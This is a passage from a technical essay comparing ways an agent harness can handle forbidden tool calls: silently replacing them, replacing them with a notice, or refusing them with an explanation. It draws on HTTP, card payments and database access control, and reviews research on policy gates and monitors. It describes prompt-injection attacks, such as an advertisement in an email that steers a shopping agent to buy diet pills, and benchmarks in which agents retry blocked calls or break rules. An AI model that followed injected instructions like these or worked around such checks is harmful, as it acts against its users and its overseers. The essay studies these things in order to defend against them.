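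AppFence supports the claim that existing programs can keep working, but it is weaker evidence about AI agents. A language model can read a notice and change its plan, which an app from 2011 couldn't do. AppFence also protected users from the app, while an agent usually works for the user, who may rely on its account of what happened. Hornyack and colleagues used simple substitutes because the apps of the time did not check for false data. They noted that an app able to detect the controls could refuse to work until the user switched them off. A capable model may well notice an empty contact list or a suspiciously constant location.

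### Which substitutions suit silence best

If knowing about the replacement wouldn't change what the agent does, a notice takes up space in the model's context without helping the task.

Path normalization passes this test. It rewrites a file path in a standard form, for example from `/work/src/../data/a.csv` to `/work/data/a.csv`. Both paths normally lead to the same file, so the agent still gets the file it asked for. The harness can check the standard form against its rules, and `/work/../etc/passwd` no longer looks like a file inside `/work`. Anthropic's Claude Code does part of this by giving hooks absolute paths for its file tools. A careful harness also has to look up the path on the real filesystem, because if `src` is a link to another folder, `src/..` leads to the parent of that folder, and deleting the pair from the path would point to the wrong file.

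Redirecting a file to a sandbox is riskier because the file is saved somewhere other than the path the agent chose. The agent can be left unaware of this only while everything it does with the file happens inside the sandbox. If the agent tells a colleague where to find the report it has written, the colleague will look in the wrong folder.

The harness can fill in an argument that the agent left unset, as GitHub's hook does with time limits. This is usually safe too, because the agent had no particular value in mind that the harness could contradict. But the value has to be generous enough that it rarely affects the result.

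The case for not telling the agent is perhaps strongest for secrets, because the agent can often do its work without knowing them. Anthropic lists adding credentials among the uses of hooks. For example, the agent might request a customer's payment history without a password, and the harness would add the password before sending the call. The agent still understands what the call does and lacks only a value it has no reason to know. Masking a secret in a result works for the same reason, as long as the agent doesn't need the value later. An agent searching a log for the cause of a crash can usually ignore an access key that appears in it.

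Masking can fail without anyone noticing, however. A hook that edits the result of one of Claude Code's built-in tools has to return it in that tool's own format. Otherwise, Claude Code ignores the edit and gives the model the original result, including the secret. Even when the masking works, the secret may remain in the company's logs because Claude Code's monitoring data captures the original output. Anthropic also warns that if a hook strips out error details Claude needs, Claude may proceed on a false assumption.

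Cutting a refund from $900 to $500 fails the test, because an agent that knew about the cut could tell the customer that the shop still owed her $400.

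## The case for replacing the call and saying so

With announced substitution, the shop's harness still refunds $500 when the agent requests $900, but the result shows that $400 is outstanding. The customer gets most of her money at once, which wouldn't happen if the harness refused the call and the agent gave up. The agent also learns about the shortfall before it takes its next planned step, closing her account, so it can first ask a manager to approve the other $400 while she can still log in and follow the claim.

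The notice adds little work, because the model has to read the result of the call anyway. The conversation also accurately records both calls, so the agent has no reason to think it requested $500 by mistake.

Engineers working on the web and on card payments faced similar problems long before AI agents existed, and in both cases they let an intermediary make a change and report it.

### How the web marks altered responses

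A web proxy passes messages between a client, such as a browser, and a server, and may alter them, for example to remove malware or protect the user's privacy. Under RFC 9110, an HTTP standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a proxy that alters the content of a successful response can replace the status code 200 (OK) with 203 (Non-Authoritative Information). The IETF's reason is that knowing about the change "might impact later decisions regarding the content", which is also the main reason for telling an agent that its call was replaced. However, the standard doesn't require the proxy to use 203.

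The 203 status code also conveys very little. *203 Non-Authoritative Information*, a post on a developer's blog, points out that the new code overwrites the original one, so the client can't see which code the server returned. The new code doesn't identify the change either. A notice to an agent should therefore include both the requested call and the executed call.

Status 206 (Partial Content) is a better model for the refund. A client can ask for part of a file, and the server may send less than the client asked for. A label on the response gives the position of the part and normally the length of the whole file, such as `bytes 0-499/1234` for the first 500 bytes of 1,234. The client must read this label to tell whether to ask for more.

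A server can forbid proxies to change its content by adding the directive `no-transform`, which they must obey. The IETF mentions medical images and scientific data as content where changes could cause problems. Under the IETF's *HTTP Caching* (2022), a client can add the same directive to its request, but proxies don't have to obey it there.

HTTP is stricter about changes to requests. With minor exceptions, a proxy must not rewrite a request's path or query, which together identify the requested resource on the server. HTTP is therefore a better precedent for redacting a result and saying so than for replacing one action with another.

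### How card networks approve part of a payment

Card networks provide a closer precedent because they change the amount of a payment. Visa introduced partial authorization in 2005 for customers whose debit or prepaid card doesn't hold enough money for a purchase. In Visa's example, a customer with $75.30 on her card tries to buy goods for $95.50. The shop's terminal sends a request for the full amount, with a flag showing that it can handle a partial approval. The bank that issued the card sends back the approved amount of $75.30, the original amount of $95.50, and a response code that means "partial approval". The till then shows the remaining $20.20, which the customer must pay some other way. If she decides not to buy the goods, the shop cancels the approval.

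The flag matters because a shop whose till couldn't split a payment might hand over the goods for $75.30. Visa doesn't allow a shop's bank to set the flag for such a till. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) include a similar flag and require shops that accept partial approvals to train their staff. They also require the issuing bank to approve or decline a cash withdrawal for the full amount requested. If a customer asks for cash back with a purchase, the bank may approve the purchase alone, but it can't approve part of the cash.

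Every later step uses the approved amount. According to the payment processor Valitor, the shop receives that amount when the payment settles and must use the same amount if it cancels the approval. An approved amount of zero counts as a decline. Likewise, once the customer has received her $500, a harness should answer any further refund request with a refusal instead of reporting a refund of $0.

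Visa counted more than 140 million partial approvals in the United States in the year to October 2016, so shops can work with partial results on a large scale. But tills run code written for partial approvals, and a language model may react to a notice in ways nobody planned. The agent also learns about the $500 refund only after the money has gone out, whereas a shop learns the approved amount before it completes the sale.

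A harness could reduce this difference by copying the flag. The refund tool could have an argument called `accept_partial`, and the harness would refuse any request above the limit unless the agent had set it. This would suit payments such as a booking deposit, where paying half may not secure the booking. HTTP has the opposite default, allowing a proxy to alter content unless the server forbids it. That default seems reasonable for redaction, because a customer record is usually still useful without the card number.

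### Returning a notice from the harness

Developers can also use the tools that rewrite calls silently to tell the model about the change. In GitHub's Copilot SDK, a developer can reduce the refund and explain the change in the same hook. The hook runs before the payment, which could still fail, so the explanation should be only that the harness changed the amount. The payment tool's result should show how much was paid. The developer also has to leave that result visible to the model, because the hook has a separate option to hide it.

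LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, informs the model of some changes by default. LangChain's *Human-in-the-Loop* describes a feature that pauses a call until a human reviewer approves, edits or rejects it. If the reviewer edits the call, LangChain places a note about the change before the result, unless the developer has switched the note off. The Claude Agent SDK has the opposite default, as the previous section described.

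A company may want to make the notice compulsory. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose an architecture in which this would be possible. They define a policy as a function:

π(I, a, c, x, s) → {allow, deny, modify, approve} × Ω

The inputs are the intent behind the task (I), the actor and its authority (a), the requested capability (c), the context (x) and the state of the system (s). The function returns one of four outcomes, where "approve" means somebody else must approve the call first. It also returns a set of obligations, Ω, which stay attached to the call while it runs. For the $900 refund, the shop's policy could return "modify" with an obligation to tell the agent.

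Sharma and Shah's examples of obligations include encrypted storage and a full record of the call, but not a notice to the agent. Their rules would still make such a notice binding. The software that runs the call must not silently drop an obligation, and an adapter that can't carry a mandatory one must reject the call. If the payment tool's adapter couldn't carry the notice, the harness would have to refuse the refund. The paper proposes a design but doesn't test it at large scale, so it leaves open how agents respond to such notices.

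### A notice for the $900 refund

The shop's harness could return this result:

```json
{
  "status": "partly_completed",
  "requested_call": "refund(900)",
  "executed_call": "refund(500)",
  "amount_refunded": 500,
  "rule": "Agents may refund each customer at most $500 in total.",
  "remaining_difference": 400,
  "reversibility": "The agent cannot reverse this refund.",
  "permitted_next_steps": [
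    "request_manager_refund(400)",
    "a message to the customer about the missing $400"
  ],
  "if_repeated": "Further refund calls for this customer will fail."
}
```

The status is "partly completed" because an agent that sees "success" may not read any further. A similar problem arises in LangChain when a reviewer answers a call in the tool's place, because the model treats the answer as a successful result. LangChain's documentation therefore tells developers not to use this option to block a call that would have had an effect.

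The harness should fill in the executed call and the amount only after the payment system confirms them. Sharma and Shah likewise forbid the part of the system that authorises an action from claiming that the action succeeded. If the payment fails, the notice has to report that nothing was refunded and that the $500 limit is still available.

Without the rule, the agent might attribute the changed amount to a fault in the payment system. The agent can calculate the remaining difference here by subtraction, but it may not be able to work out the difference for other substitutes. When the harness runs `deactivate` in place of `delete`, for instance, the difference is that the customer's data still exists. The notice should also give the date of any later purge and name whoever can erase the data sooner.

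The next steps are worded as options instead of orders, partly because Claude may treat text that resembles a system command as an attack. They also have to be steps the agent can take. If the shop has no way for an agent to contact a manager, listing that option will waste a call and may lead the agent to promise the customer something it can't arrange.

Other substitutes need different fields. A notice about redaction must not repeat the hidden value, so it should name the masked field and warn the agent not to write the mask back. An email waiting in an outbox has no final result yet. HTTP has a status for this situation, 202 (Accepted), which means the server has taken the request but may never carry it out. The IETF advises servers to include the current status in the response, along with a way to check it later. The harness could similarly return "queued, not sent" with a reference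 number that the agent can look up.

### Ignored notices, crowded context and repeated calls

An agent may overlook the notice, and HTTP's history gives some reason to expect this. Earlier versions of HTTP required proxies to add a `Warning` header to any response they transformed. The IETF dropped the header in 2022 because few systems generated it or showed it to users. Visa's design is more reliable because it puts the approved amount in the field that held the requested amount, so a till that reads only this field still gets the right number. The sample notice does something similar if the payment tool normally reports its result in `amount_refunded`.

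Language models seem to use this kind of information, though not reliably, as the YoloFS tests showed. An agent that misses the notice about the refund is in roughly the same position as one that never got it, and the $500 limit still holds. But a developer may approve a riskier substitution on the assumption that the agent will read the notice.

Notices also take up space in the model's context. The sample notice is roughly 150 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), which is trivial for one refund. But a coding agent that writes 200 files to a redirected folder would accumulate about 30,000 tokens of nearly identical notices. The harness could explain the redirection once and then return only the actual path.

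Current documentation most directly supports the objection that the agent may repeat the call. LangChain advises reviewers to edit arguments conservatively, because after a significant change the model may "potentially execute the tool multiple times or take unexpected actions". LangChain doesn't report how often this happens. The warning covers edits in general, so it also applies to silent substitution. An agent that requests $900 and sees $500 in the result can spot the discrepancy without being told, and may try to correct it.

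A notice could still make the agent more likely to repeat the call, because it shows that the task is unfinished. Suppose a reviewer redirects an agent's email to a colleague instead of the client it was meant for. If the agent knows that the client has received nothing, it may well try to email the client again. The IETF expects similar behaviour on the web. RFC 9110 says that a server usually tries to send everything requested, since sending less will probably lead to another request for the rest.

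On the web, that second request is usually harmless and may succeed. Another refund request from the shop's agent can't succeed, so the notice has to rule out retrying and offer an alternative. If the agent retries anyway, the harness should refuse and explain the limit. For actions such as emails, where every repeat has a new effect, the harness can store the forbidden call and hold any close match for review.

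### Building the safer behaviour into the tool

A developer can avoid most of these problems by offering a tool that is already safe. The shop could remove `delete` from the agent's list of functions and add `archive`, with the description "Hides the account and keeps all its data. Never erases anything." When the agent requests `archive`, the harness runs it, so there is no replacement to announce.

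The agent also learns about the restriction earlier, because it reads the description before it makes a plan. It can then tell the customer at the start that it can close her account but not erase her data. With a notice, it finds out only after it has requested the deletion, which it may already have promised her.

Sharma and Shah's architecture makes this kind of honesty a general rule. Every call must match the tool's published contract, including the declared side effects and whether the call is safe to repeat. A tool that secretly archives the account when its contract specifies deletion would break the rule.

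The same approach works for refunds. The description of a tool called `refund_up_to` could state that it pays the requested amount or whatever remains under the limit, whichever is smaller. If the agent calls `refund_up_to(900)` when $500 remains, a $500 payment matches the description. The tool still has to report the amount it paid, because a fixed description can't include how much of the limit each customer has left.

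Contracts work less well for general-purpose tools. A company can't describe every safe and unsafe use of a command line in advance, and an agent with command-line access may be able to erase the account without using `archive`. The harness still has to check each call to such tools as it arrives. If the company removes `delete`, it also can no longer tell from its logs how often agents try to erase an account.

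The description also has to be true. Sharma and Shah acknowledge that their rules depend on accurate declarations and that the system needs other checks to catch undeclared side effects. If the shop built `archive` on a soft delete that expires, as Azure Key Vault's does, the tool's description would be false.

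## The case for refusing the call and explaining why

When the shop's agent requests a $900 refund, the enforcement point can detect that the amount is over the limit, but it has no information about why the customer wants the money. She might be glad to have $500 today, or she might prefer to wait for a manager to approve the full amount or to take a replacement. The agent has read the conversation and can ask her. If the harness runs `refund(500)` instead, she loses that choice, and a notice afterward comes too late to restore it.

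With denial with feedback, the harness runs nothing and returns a message like this:

```
Not run: refund(900). No money has left the shop's account.
Rule: agents may refund each customer at most $500 in total. $500 remains.
Permitted: refund up to $500, or request_manager_refund(900).
```

If the agent then calls `refund(500)`, the customer gets the same amount as with substitution, though this takes an extra call. But the agent chose the amount, and the system executes the call it requested.

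Refusal is also easier to build. The company doesn't have to design a substitute action for every rule, and the harness doesn't have to match a retried $900 request to an earlier $500 payment. Refusal works even for calls that the harness can block but not replace, such as a refund that needs a manager's signature.

### The Truman model

Database researchers faced the same choice two decades ago. Suppose a university lets each student see only her own grades, and a student sends a query that covers everyone's. *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control* (Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues, 2004) contrasts two ways to handle it. In the Truman model, the database silently rewrites the query to use only data the student may see. The name comes from *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know he lives on a television set. In the non-Truman model, the database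 either answers the query exactly as written or rejects it and tells the student.

Byun (2004), in *Access Control by Query Modification*, a set of seminar slides, works through their example. The administrator defines a view (a stored query that users can treat as a table) called `MyGrades`, which contains only the current student's rows. The student asks for the average grade:

```sql
SELECT avg(grade) FROM Grades;
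```

Under the Truman model, the database runs this instead:

```sql
SELECT avg(grade) FROM MyGrades;
```

Suppose the table holds three grades: 65 for Alice, 85 for Ben and 90 for Chloe. The average is 80, but when Alice asks for it, she gets 65 and concludes that she is average. If she asks which students are above the average, she gets an empty list, because 65 is not above 65. Kanza, Mendelzon and colleagues add the case where she asks for the highest grade in the class, in *Authorization-Transparent Access Control for XML Under the Non-Truman Model*. Although Alice has the lowest grade, she gets her own 65 back and may think she came top.

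Formally, if D is the whole database and Dᵤ is the part that Alice may see, the system replaces her query Q with a query Qₛ such that Qₛ(D) = Q(Dᵤ). Each answer is therefore correct for a database in which she is the only student. The three answers also agree with one another, so she can't find the error by comparing them. She would have to ask how many students there are and question the answer, which would be one.

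The idea of silent rewriting predates the term. Byun describes a 1974 proposal by Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong, and a commercial version from the database company Oracle. In the 1974 scheme, if Smith may see only his own record and asks for Jones's salary, the system adds a condition to his query that the employee's name must be Smith. No employee is called both Jones and Smith, so the query returns nothing.

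Stonebraker and Wong had more trouble with averages. One of their options was to rewrite only averages that had a condition and leave averages over a whole table unrestricted. Suppose Adam may see only the toy department's records. If he asks for the average salary, he gets the figure for the whole company, but if he adds a condition that excludes nobody, he gets the figure for the toy department.

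### How a database decides what to refuse

The non-Truman model needs a test for whether a query is valid. A query is unconditionally valid if another query that uses only the views the user may access gives the same answer for every possible state of the database. Alice's request for the average of her own grades passes, even if she writes it against the full table.

A query can also be conditionally valid. If students may see the average for any course with more than ten students, a request for the average in course 101 is valid only if more than ten students take that course. The two queries then have to agree only on databases that look the same as the current one through the user's views, rather than on every possible database.

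This test is hard to carry out. Kanza and colleagues note that the problem may be undecidable, which means no algorithm can settle every case. A practical system therefore has to refuse some queries it could safely have answered.

*Blockaid*, by Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, shows that refusal can still work for ordinary web applications. The system sits between an application and its database, and either answers a query in full or returns an error. Its decision can depend on earlier queries. For example, it refuses a calendar application's query for the title of event 5 unless the application has already looked up the user's attendance and found that she is going. In tests on three existing applications, Blockaid never wrongly refused a query, and it added 2–12% to the typical page load time once it had stored its earlier decisions.

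The applications did need some changes. The shopping software Spree fetched a customer's order first and checked afterwards whether the user was allowed to see it. Blockaid would refuse the fetch, so a developer has to reorder the code. Silent rewriting avoids this work, as it did for the phone apps that ran under AppFence.

The grades example is a strong argument against silent substitution but a weaker one against announced substitution. If the database had returned "65, the average of your own grades", Alice would have known what the number meant. Rejection still has an advantage when the call changes something rather than only returning information. Alice can ignore an average she doesn't need, but an unwanted payment or a changed booking has consequences even if the agent knows about it.

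### Refusals that guide the agent

Wen Zhang, the lead author of *Blockaid*, also co-wrote *Sapien*, the policy engine that checks refunds against the transaction history. Sapien shows the agent its policy before the work starts. When it denies a call, the message gives the argument that failed, the condition it failed and that condition's source code. An agent that tries to pay the wrong amount on an invoice can see from the code that the amount has to match the invoice.

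How well refusing and explaining works depends on the task. On Toolathlon's long tasks, Tiffany and colleagues found that Sapien blocked about two calls per task and that the agent resolved 84% of the blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of shorter tasks, the agent followed only 17 of 54 denials (31%) with an allowed call, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a denial failed. Most of those denials blocked the action the user had asked for, such as a change to a scheduled payment, so the agent had no alternative and either repeated the call or gave up.

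Sometimes the policy itself was wrong. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Explaining the refusal can't help much there, because the agent can satisfy the policy only by using a name that isn't in the database. Such failures were rare enough that the agent completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Sapien than without it.

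*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that also tells the agent where acceptable values can come from. It stores prompts, tool calls and results as database tables and tracks which records each value came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to reorder a shirt. While looking in the user's email for a verification code, the agent reads an advertisement with instructions to buy diet pills and tries to add them to the cart. The call looks like any other purchase. But the policy requires the product to come from the matching row of the order history, so the harness blocks the call and returns the message "Buy shirt from order history".

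The agent also receives the condition that failed and the names of the tables it should use. It must then write a database query that selects the new arguments from those tables, and the harness checks the result before running anything. The agent still chooses the alternative, but it must show that its choice is based on permitted data.

Summers and colleagues compared this method with nine existing defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in what the agent reads while shopping, using GitHub or handling everyday errands. With their method, an agent using Qwen3 235B completed 61% of tasks, and no attack succeeded. Six of the other defences stopped most attacks, but the agent completed few tasks. With the remaining three, it completed many tasks, but many attacks succeeded.

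They then kept the rules the same and varied only what happened after a violation:

| Response to a violation | Change in task success compared with no defence |
|---|---|
| End the run | −36.2 percentage points |
| Block the call and return "You have violated a security policy." | −10.5 points |
| Block the call and return the specific explanation | +6.5 points |

Attacks almost never succeeded in any of the three versions, so the explanation did not improve protection, but it raised task success by 17 points over the generic message. The gain over no defence probably arises because an undefended agent that follows an attacker's instructions often fails to finish the user's task.

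The effect may be smaller for a typical company. A language model wrote separate policies for the benchmark's tasks, guided by examples that the researchers had corrected by hand. One policy, "Buy shirt from order history", almost repeats the user's request. An agent would learn much less about what to do next from a general rule such as a refund limit. The experiment also didn't test substituting a safer call, so it can't show whether an explained refusal works better than an announced substitution.

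### When blocking a call raises task success

Blocking can also help when nobody is attacking the agent. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where an agent handles customers' requests under a written policy that the tools don't enforce. For example, the cancellation tool cancels any existing booking, even if the fare rules forbid it. In 78% of its failures, the small model gpt-4o-mini left the booking database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

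Reddy and colleagues placed four checks, which they call gates, in front of the tools. A gate is a function

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

and uses ordinary code rather than a language model. One gate blocks cancellations that the fare rules forbid. The second checks baggage changes, the third blocks changes to the number of passengers, and the fourth blocks changes to any record that the agent hasn't read. A rejected call leaves the database untouched, and the agent receives the reason in place of a result.

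The gates raised gpt-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% on 50 tasks with five attempts each. A repeat with 15 attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent could be expected to solve five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The stronger model gpt-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that result comes from a single set of five attempts per task, and the true gain could be close to zero.

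The gates helped because the forbidden change often made the task fail. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate checks the booking itself, so the false information doesn't affect the result. Agents with gates solved this task in all 16 attempts, while those without solved it at most once in 16. Presumably the right outcome was to leave the booking alone and refuse the customer's request. A harness that substituted another action, such as moving her to another flight, would have changed the booking anyway.

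Refusal also limits the damage from a badly written rule. In an audit, all 161 rejections by the cancellation gate, which was responsible for nearly all of the gain, were correct. Only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 rejections were. The other 40 blocked legitimate changes, but a harness that substituted its own baggage change each time could have written 40 errors into the database.

The size of the benefit depends on the tools. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the tools already reject most forbidden calls, the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 attempts without gates and 37 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Part of the drop came from a bug that blocked the agent's corrected retries. Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates for the same airline tasks they tested them on, and they can't tell how much of the gain came from blocking the call and how much from giving the agent a reason.

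### The cost of refusal

A refusal leaves the system in a known state, but that state can be bad. If an agent cancels a customer's flight and the harness then blocks the replacement booking, the customer has no flight. Refusing a rent payment can make it late. In such cases, the refusal helps only if the agent finds another way to finish the task.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found in *The Verifier Tax* that agents often don't. They ran 2,970 attempts at the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, using two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They compared a plain agent with two versions in which the same model also planned each step and checked each action before it ran. In one of these versions, the checker's instructions also stated the policy's safety rules. After a rejection, the agent could read the criticism and revise its action, with up to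 three attempts per turn. If the checker rejected all three, the harness ran the last one anyway.

The checker intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. After a block, the success rate ranged from about 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks to almost zero on retail tasks. The versions with a checker also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the "tax" in the paper's title.

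These numbers probably overstate how much refusal itself reduces task success. The recovery rate is less alarming given that the models were bad at these tasks in general. They succeeded in only 21.3% of runs without a rejection or a tool error, and in 18.7% of runs with rejections but no tool errors. The near-zero figure for GPT-OSS-20B in retail is also based on only three safety rejections.

The extra tokens come largely from a planner and a checker that run at every step, whether or not they reject anything. A harness that used a language model to choose substitutes would use a similar number of extra tokens, while the airline gates of Reddy and colleagues need no model calls. After a refusal, the agent still has to try again. In the Sapien tests, each attempt took between 4 and 11 seconds on average.

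Sah and colleagues conclude that a checker should offer the agent a way to recover instead of only blocking it. In one of their runs, the agent tried to change a flight without verifying the customer's identity, and the checker rejected the call and listed the accepted proofs of identity. The agent apologised, asked the customer for her details and completed the task within the rules. Substituting another call could not have worked, because only the customer had those details.

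The AgentDyn experiment suggests that better feedback can recover much of the loss, since the specific explanation turned a 10.5-point drop in task success into a gain. But a clear explanation isn't always enough. In *The Verifier Tax*, the agent usually failed even though the checkers' feedback explained what was wrong. Qwen3 235B is also more than ten times the size of either model in that study, so a more capable agent may account for some of the difference in results.

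More attempts are unlikely to help an agent that is stuck. In the τ-bench runs, fewer than 5% of rejections were followed by another in the same turn. In the 28 runs where an agent was rejected three times in a row, the checker gave the same reason each time, and only one run succeeded. Tiffany and colleagues report that agents restricted to a plain list of permitted tools sometimes retried until they hit a limit of 200. The harness should therefore stop the agent after two or three identical refusals and pass the request to a person.

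## Whether the replacement still serves the user's purpose

When a call is refused, the agent has to find the next action itself, and the tests of refusal show that it often fails. With substitution, the harness chooses the next action, so the user benefits only if it is one she would want.

### Two monitors for one policy

The formal theory of edit automata gives little help here. Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, came across the problem while trying to prove, as an exercise, that the market example of Ligatti and colleagues enforces its own policy, which is that customers pay for the apples they take. Ligatti and colleagues drew an automaton for it by hand, and also proved a theorem that shows how to construct an automaton for any such policy. Bielova and Massacci built the second automaton and found that the two behave differently as soon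 as the customer breaks the rule:

| What the customer does | Output expected from the policy's description | Hand-drawn automaton | Constructed automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes 1, browses, pays for 2, takes 2 | warning, browse, pay for 2, take 2 | warning, take 2, pay for 2 | nothing |
| takes 1, pays for 2, takes 2 | pay for 2, take 2 | warning | nothing |

Both automata are sound and transparent, but the constructed automaton outputs only the longest valid beginning of a run. It holds back the unpaid apple and everything after it until the whole run becomes valid. That never happens, so the customer also loses a later purchase that she paid for. Bielova and Massacci conclude that "the only available theoretical fix is amputation".

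Bielova and Massacci (2012) note that soundness and transparency can't distinguish a monitor that makes a small change from one that drops the whole run. They propose treating a run as repeated rounds and removing only the bad ones. At the market, one unpaid apple would no longer affect the next purchase. This makes the monitor more predictable, but the customer still doesn't get the unpaid apple.

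In *A Modular Runtime Enforcement Model using Multi-Traces*, Taleb, Hallé and Khoury separate the choice of replacement from the policy. They consider a rule that every opened file must eventually be closed, and a program that leaves its last file open. A monitor could close the file or delete the operation that opened it. It could also delete every file operation in the run, including the correct ones, which would also satisfy the usual definition of enforcement. Their monitor therefore generates every change it can make, discards the results that break the policy, and then uses a separate ranking to pick the best of the rest.

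For the $900 refund, the candidates might include every smaller refund and a request to a manager. The policy removes the refunds above $500. A ranking by money paid today selects `refund(500)`, while one that favours settling the whole claim at once selects the request to a manager. Neither ranking selects the one-cent refund, although soundness and transparency allow it. The user's purpose can affect the choice only through the ranking, so it matters who writes it and what they know about her.

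### Replacements written in advance

The simplest arrangement is for a person to choose each replacement when writing the rule. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language for this. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and a response. The response can stop the action, ask the user to inspect it, make the model re-examine it, or run a predefined action with `invoke_action`. The shop's refund rule might look roughly like this:

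```
rule @cap_refund
trigger refund
check exceeds_remaining_limit
enforce invoke_action(refund, remaining_limit)
end
```

Anyone can read the rule and predict what it will do. But its author has to pick the same replacement for every customer, without seeing any of the conversations. That works when nearly everybody would want that replacement. For example, few passengers would object if a self-driving car stopped at a red light instead of driving on.

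Substitution works less well for payments. In one example from *AgentSpec*, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, her son, but a similar request might later send money to a different Bob, such as a new colleague. If the recipient isn't a verified family member, Wang and colleagues' rule asks the user to confirm the payment instead of replacing the recipient, since only she knows which Bob she meant.

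Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three settings. With agents that run code, it prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions across 25 types of vulnerability. In simulated household tasks, it eliminated the hazardous actions in all ten categories, and self-driving cars obeyed the law in every scenario tested. The checks took milliseconds. Rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, were less reliable, catching 87% of the risky code and keeping the cars within the law in five of eight scenarios.

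These figures count the harm that AgentSpec prevented. They don't separate replacements from the other three responses, so they can't show how often a replacement gave the user what she wanted. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, rates the AgentSpec evidence at moderate risk of bias, the grade it gives to studies with clear methods but hand-picked benchmarks and no independent replication.

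### Searching for a permitted edit

A harness can also look for a replacement when the call arrives. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, write the policy in Lean 4, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. LeanGuard allows a call if a permit covers it, it meets every requirement that applies, no prohibition rules it out, and none of the checks produces an error. For a call that fails, a search looks for different arguments x′ that satisfy

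∃ x′ ∈ C : EditOK(x, x′) ∧ D(x′) = allow

Here x stands for the agent's original arguments, C for a finite list of candidate edits, and D for the policy's decision given the current state and history. EditOK defines which edits preserve the user's intent, the condition that soundness and transparency do not include.

In Sankar and colleagues' example, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent tries to spend another 70. The search can reduce this to 40 if the task allows a smaller amount. Spending one unit would also satisfy the policy, so the order of the candidates matters. The search tries at most 32 candidates, starting with the most preferred, and returns the first one it can prove acceptable.

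The proof guarantees that the policy allows the new call, but not that EditOK describes what this particular user wants, because somebody had to write that definition. Having a language model write a definition from each user's request would be risky. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which models correctly translated only 25–34% of natural-language descriptions into a formal planning language, though newer models may do better.

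Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, using five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without it, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and with it they executed none. After the runs had finished, the researchers replayed all 1,613 policy denials and sorted them by what it would have taken to fix the call:

| What the denied call needed | Denials |
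|---|---|
| Different argument values | 252 |
| A different tool, from those the agent may use | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the action had already been done | 191 |
| Nothing, because the policy rules the action out | 153 |

Editing the arguments could therefore help with only 16% of the denials. For the 344 denials in the last two rows, there was no tool call to repair, and a harness that always substituted something would probably have made a change nobody needed. The 185 denials in the fourth row needed an answer from the customer, which no search can supply.

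The search found a proven repair for 88 (35%) of the 252 denials caused by argument values, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Of these repairs, 64 sent a refund to the order's original payment method and 18 charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate. The search repaired 64 of the 65 denied returns, but only 4 of the 58 denied phone bill payments and none of the 38 denied flight bookings. It worked best where the policy nearly specifies the alternative. A developer could probably have covered most of the 88 cases with two predefined replacements.

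### What the repairs would have achieved

The agents never received these repairs, so the experiment can't show what effect they would have had. Sankar and colleagues could only check whether the agent later made the repaired call on its own. The task succeeded in 16 of the 22 cases where it did (73%) and in 7 of the 66 where it didn't (11%).

This difference doesn't mean that making the repaired call for the agent would have raised its success rate from 11% to 73%. An agent that works out the right call is probably handling the rest of the task better too, and its task may be easier. It may also have found the call by asking the customer, a step that a harness would have skipped if it changed the payment method by itself. LeanGuard would prevent that where approval is required, because it ties approval to the exact arguments the customer saw.

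One case suggests that the search can find what the user needs. The smallest model requested payment of a phone bill that wasn't overdue, and the search proposed the customer's overdue bill instead. In another task with the same bills, an agent that was told why its call was denied made the same switch and succeeded.

Sankar and colleagues tested explained denials on live agents. In one version, the agent learned only that its call had not run. In the other, it also received the rule it had broken and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. Adding the rule and hint reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the share of denied actions that the agent later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%.

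Task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance. Four of the five models improved, while the largest fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. The hints can't explain most of that fall, because in 35 of the 43 tasks that the largest model solved only without hints, the agent with hints never had a call denied. The overall gain is much smaller than the 17 points that Summers and colleagues measured for specific explanations, perhaps because well over half of the runs here contained no denial.

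Tests with live agents show that explaining a refusal has a modest effect, but the evidence for repair comes entirely from replays. Even with hints, agents recovered fewer than one in ten denied actions, so repair could still help. But many of the remaining actions could not be fixed by changing their arguments, and some had no permitted version.

No method of choosing a substitute can help if the policy permits nothing useful. For example, a harness that may not make bookings cannot get a customer a hotel room. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Sankar and colleagues let the agent read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

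### Letting the model generate the alternative

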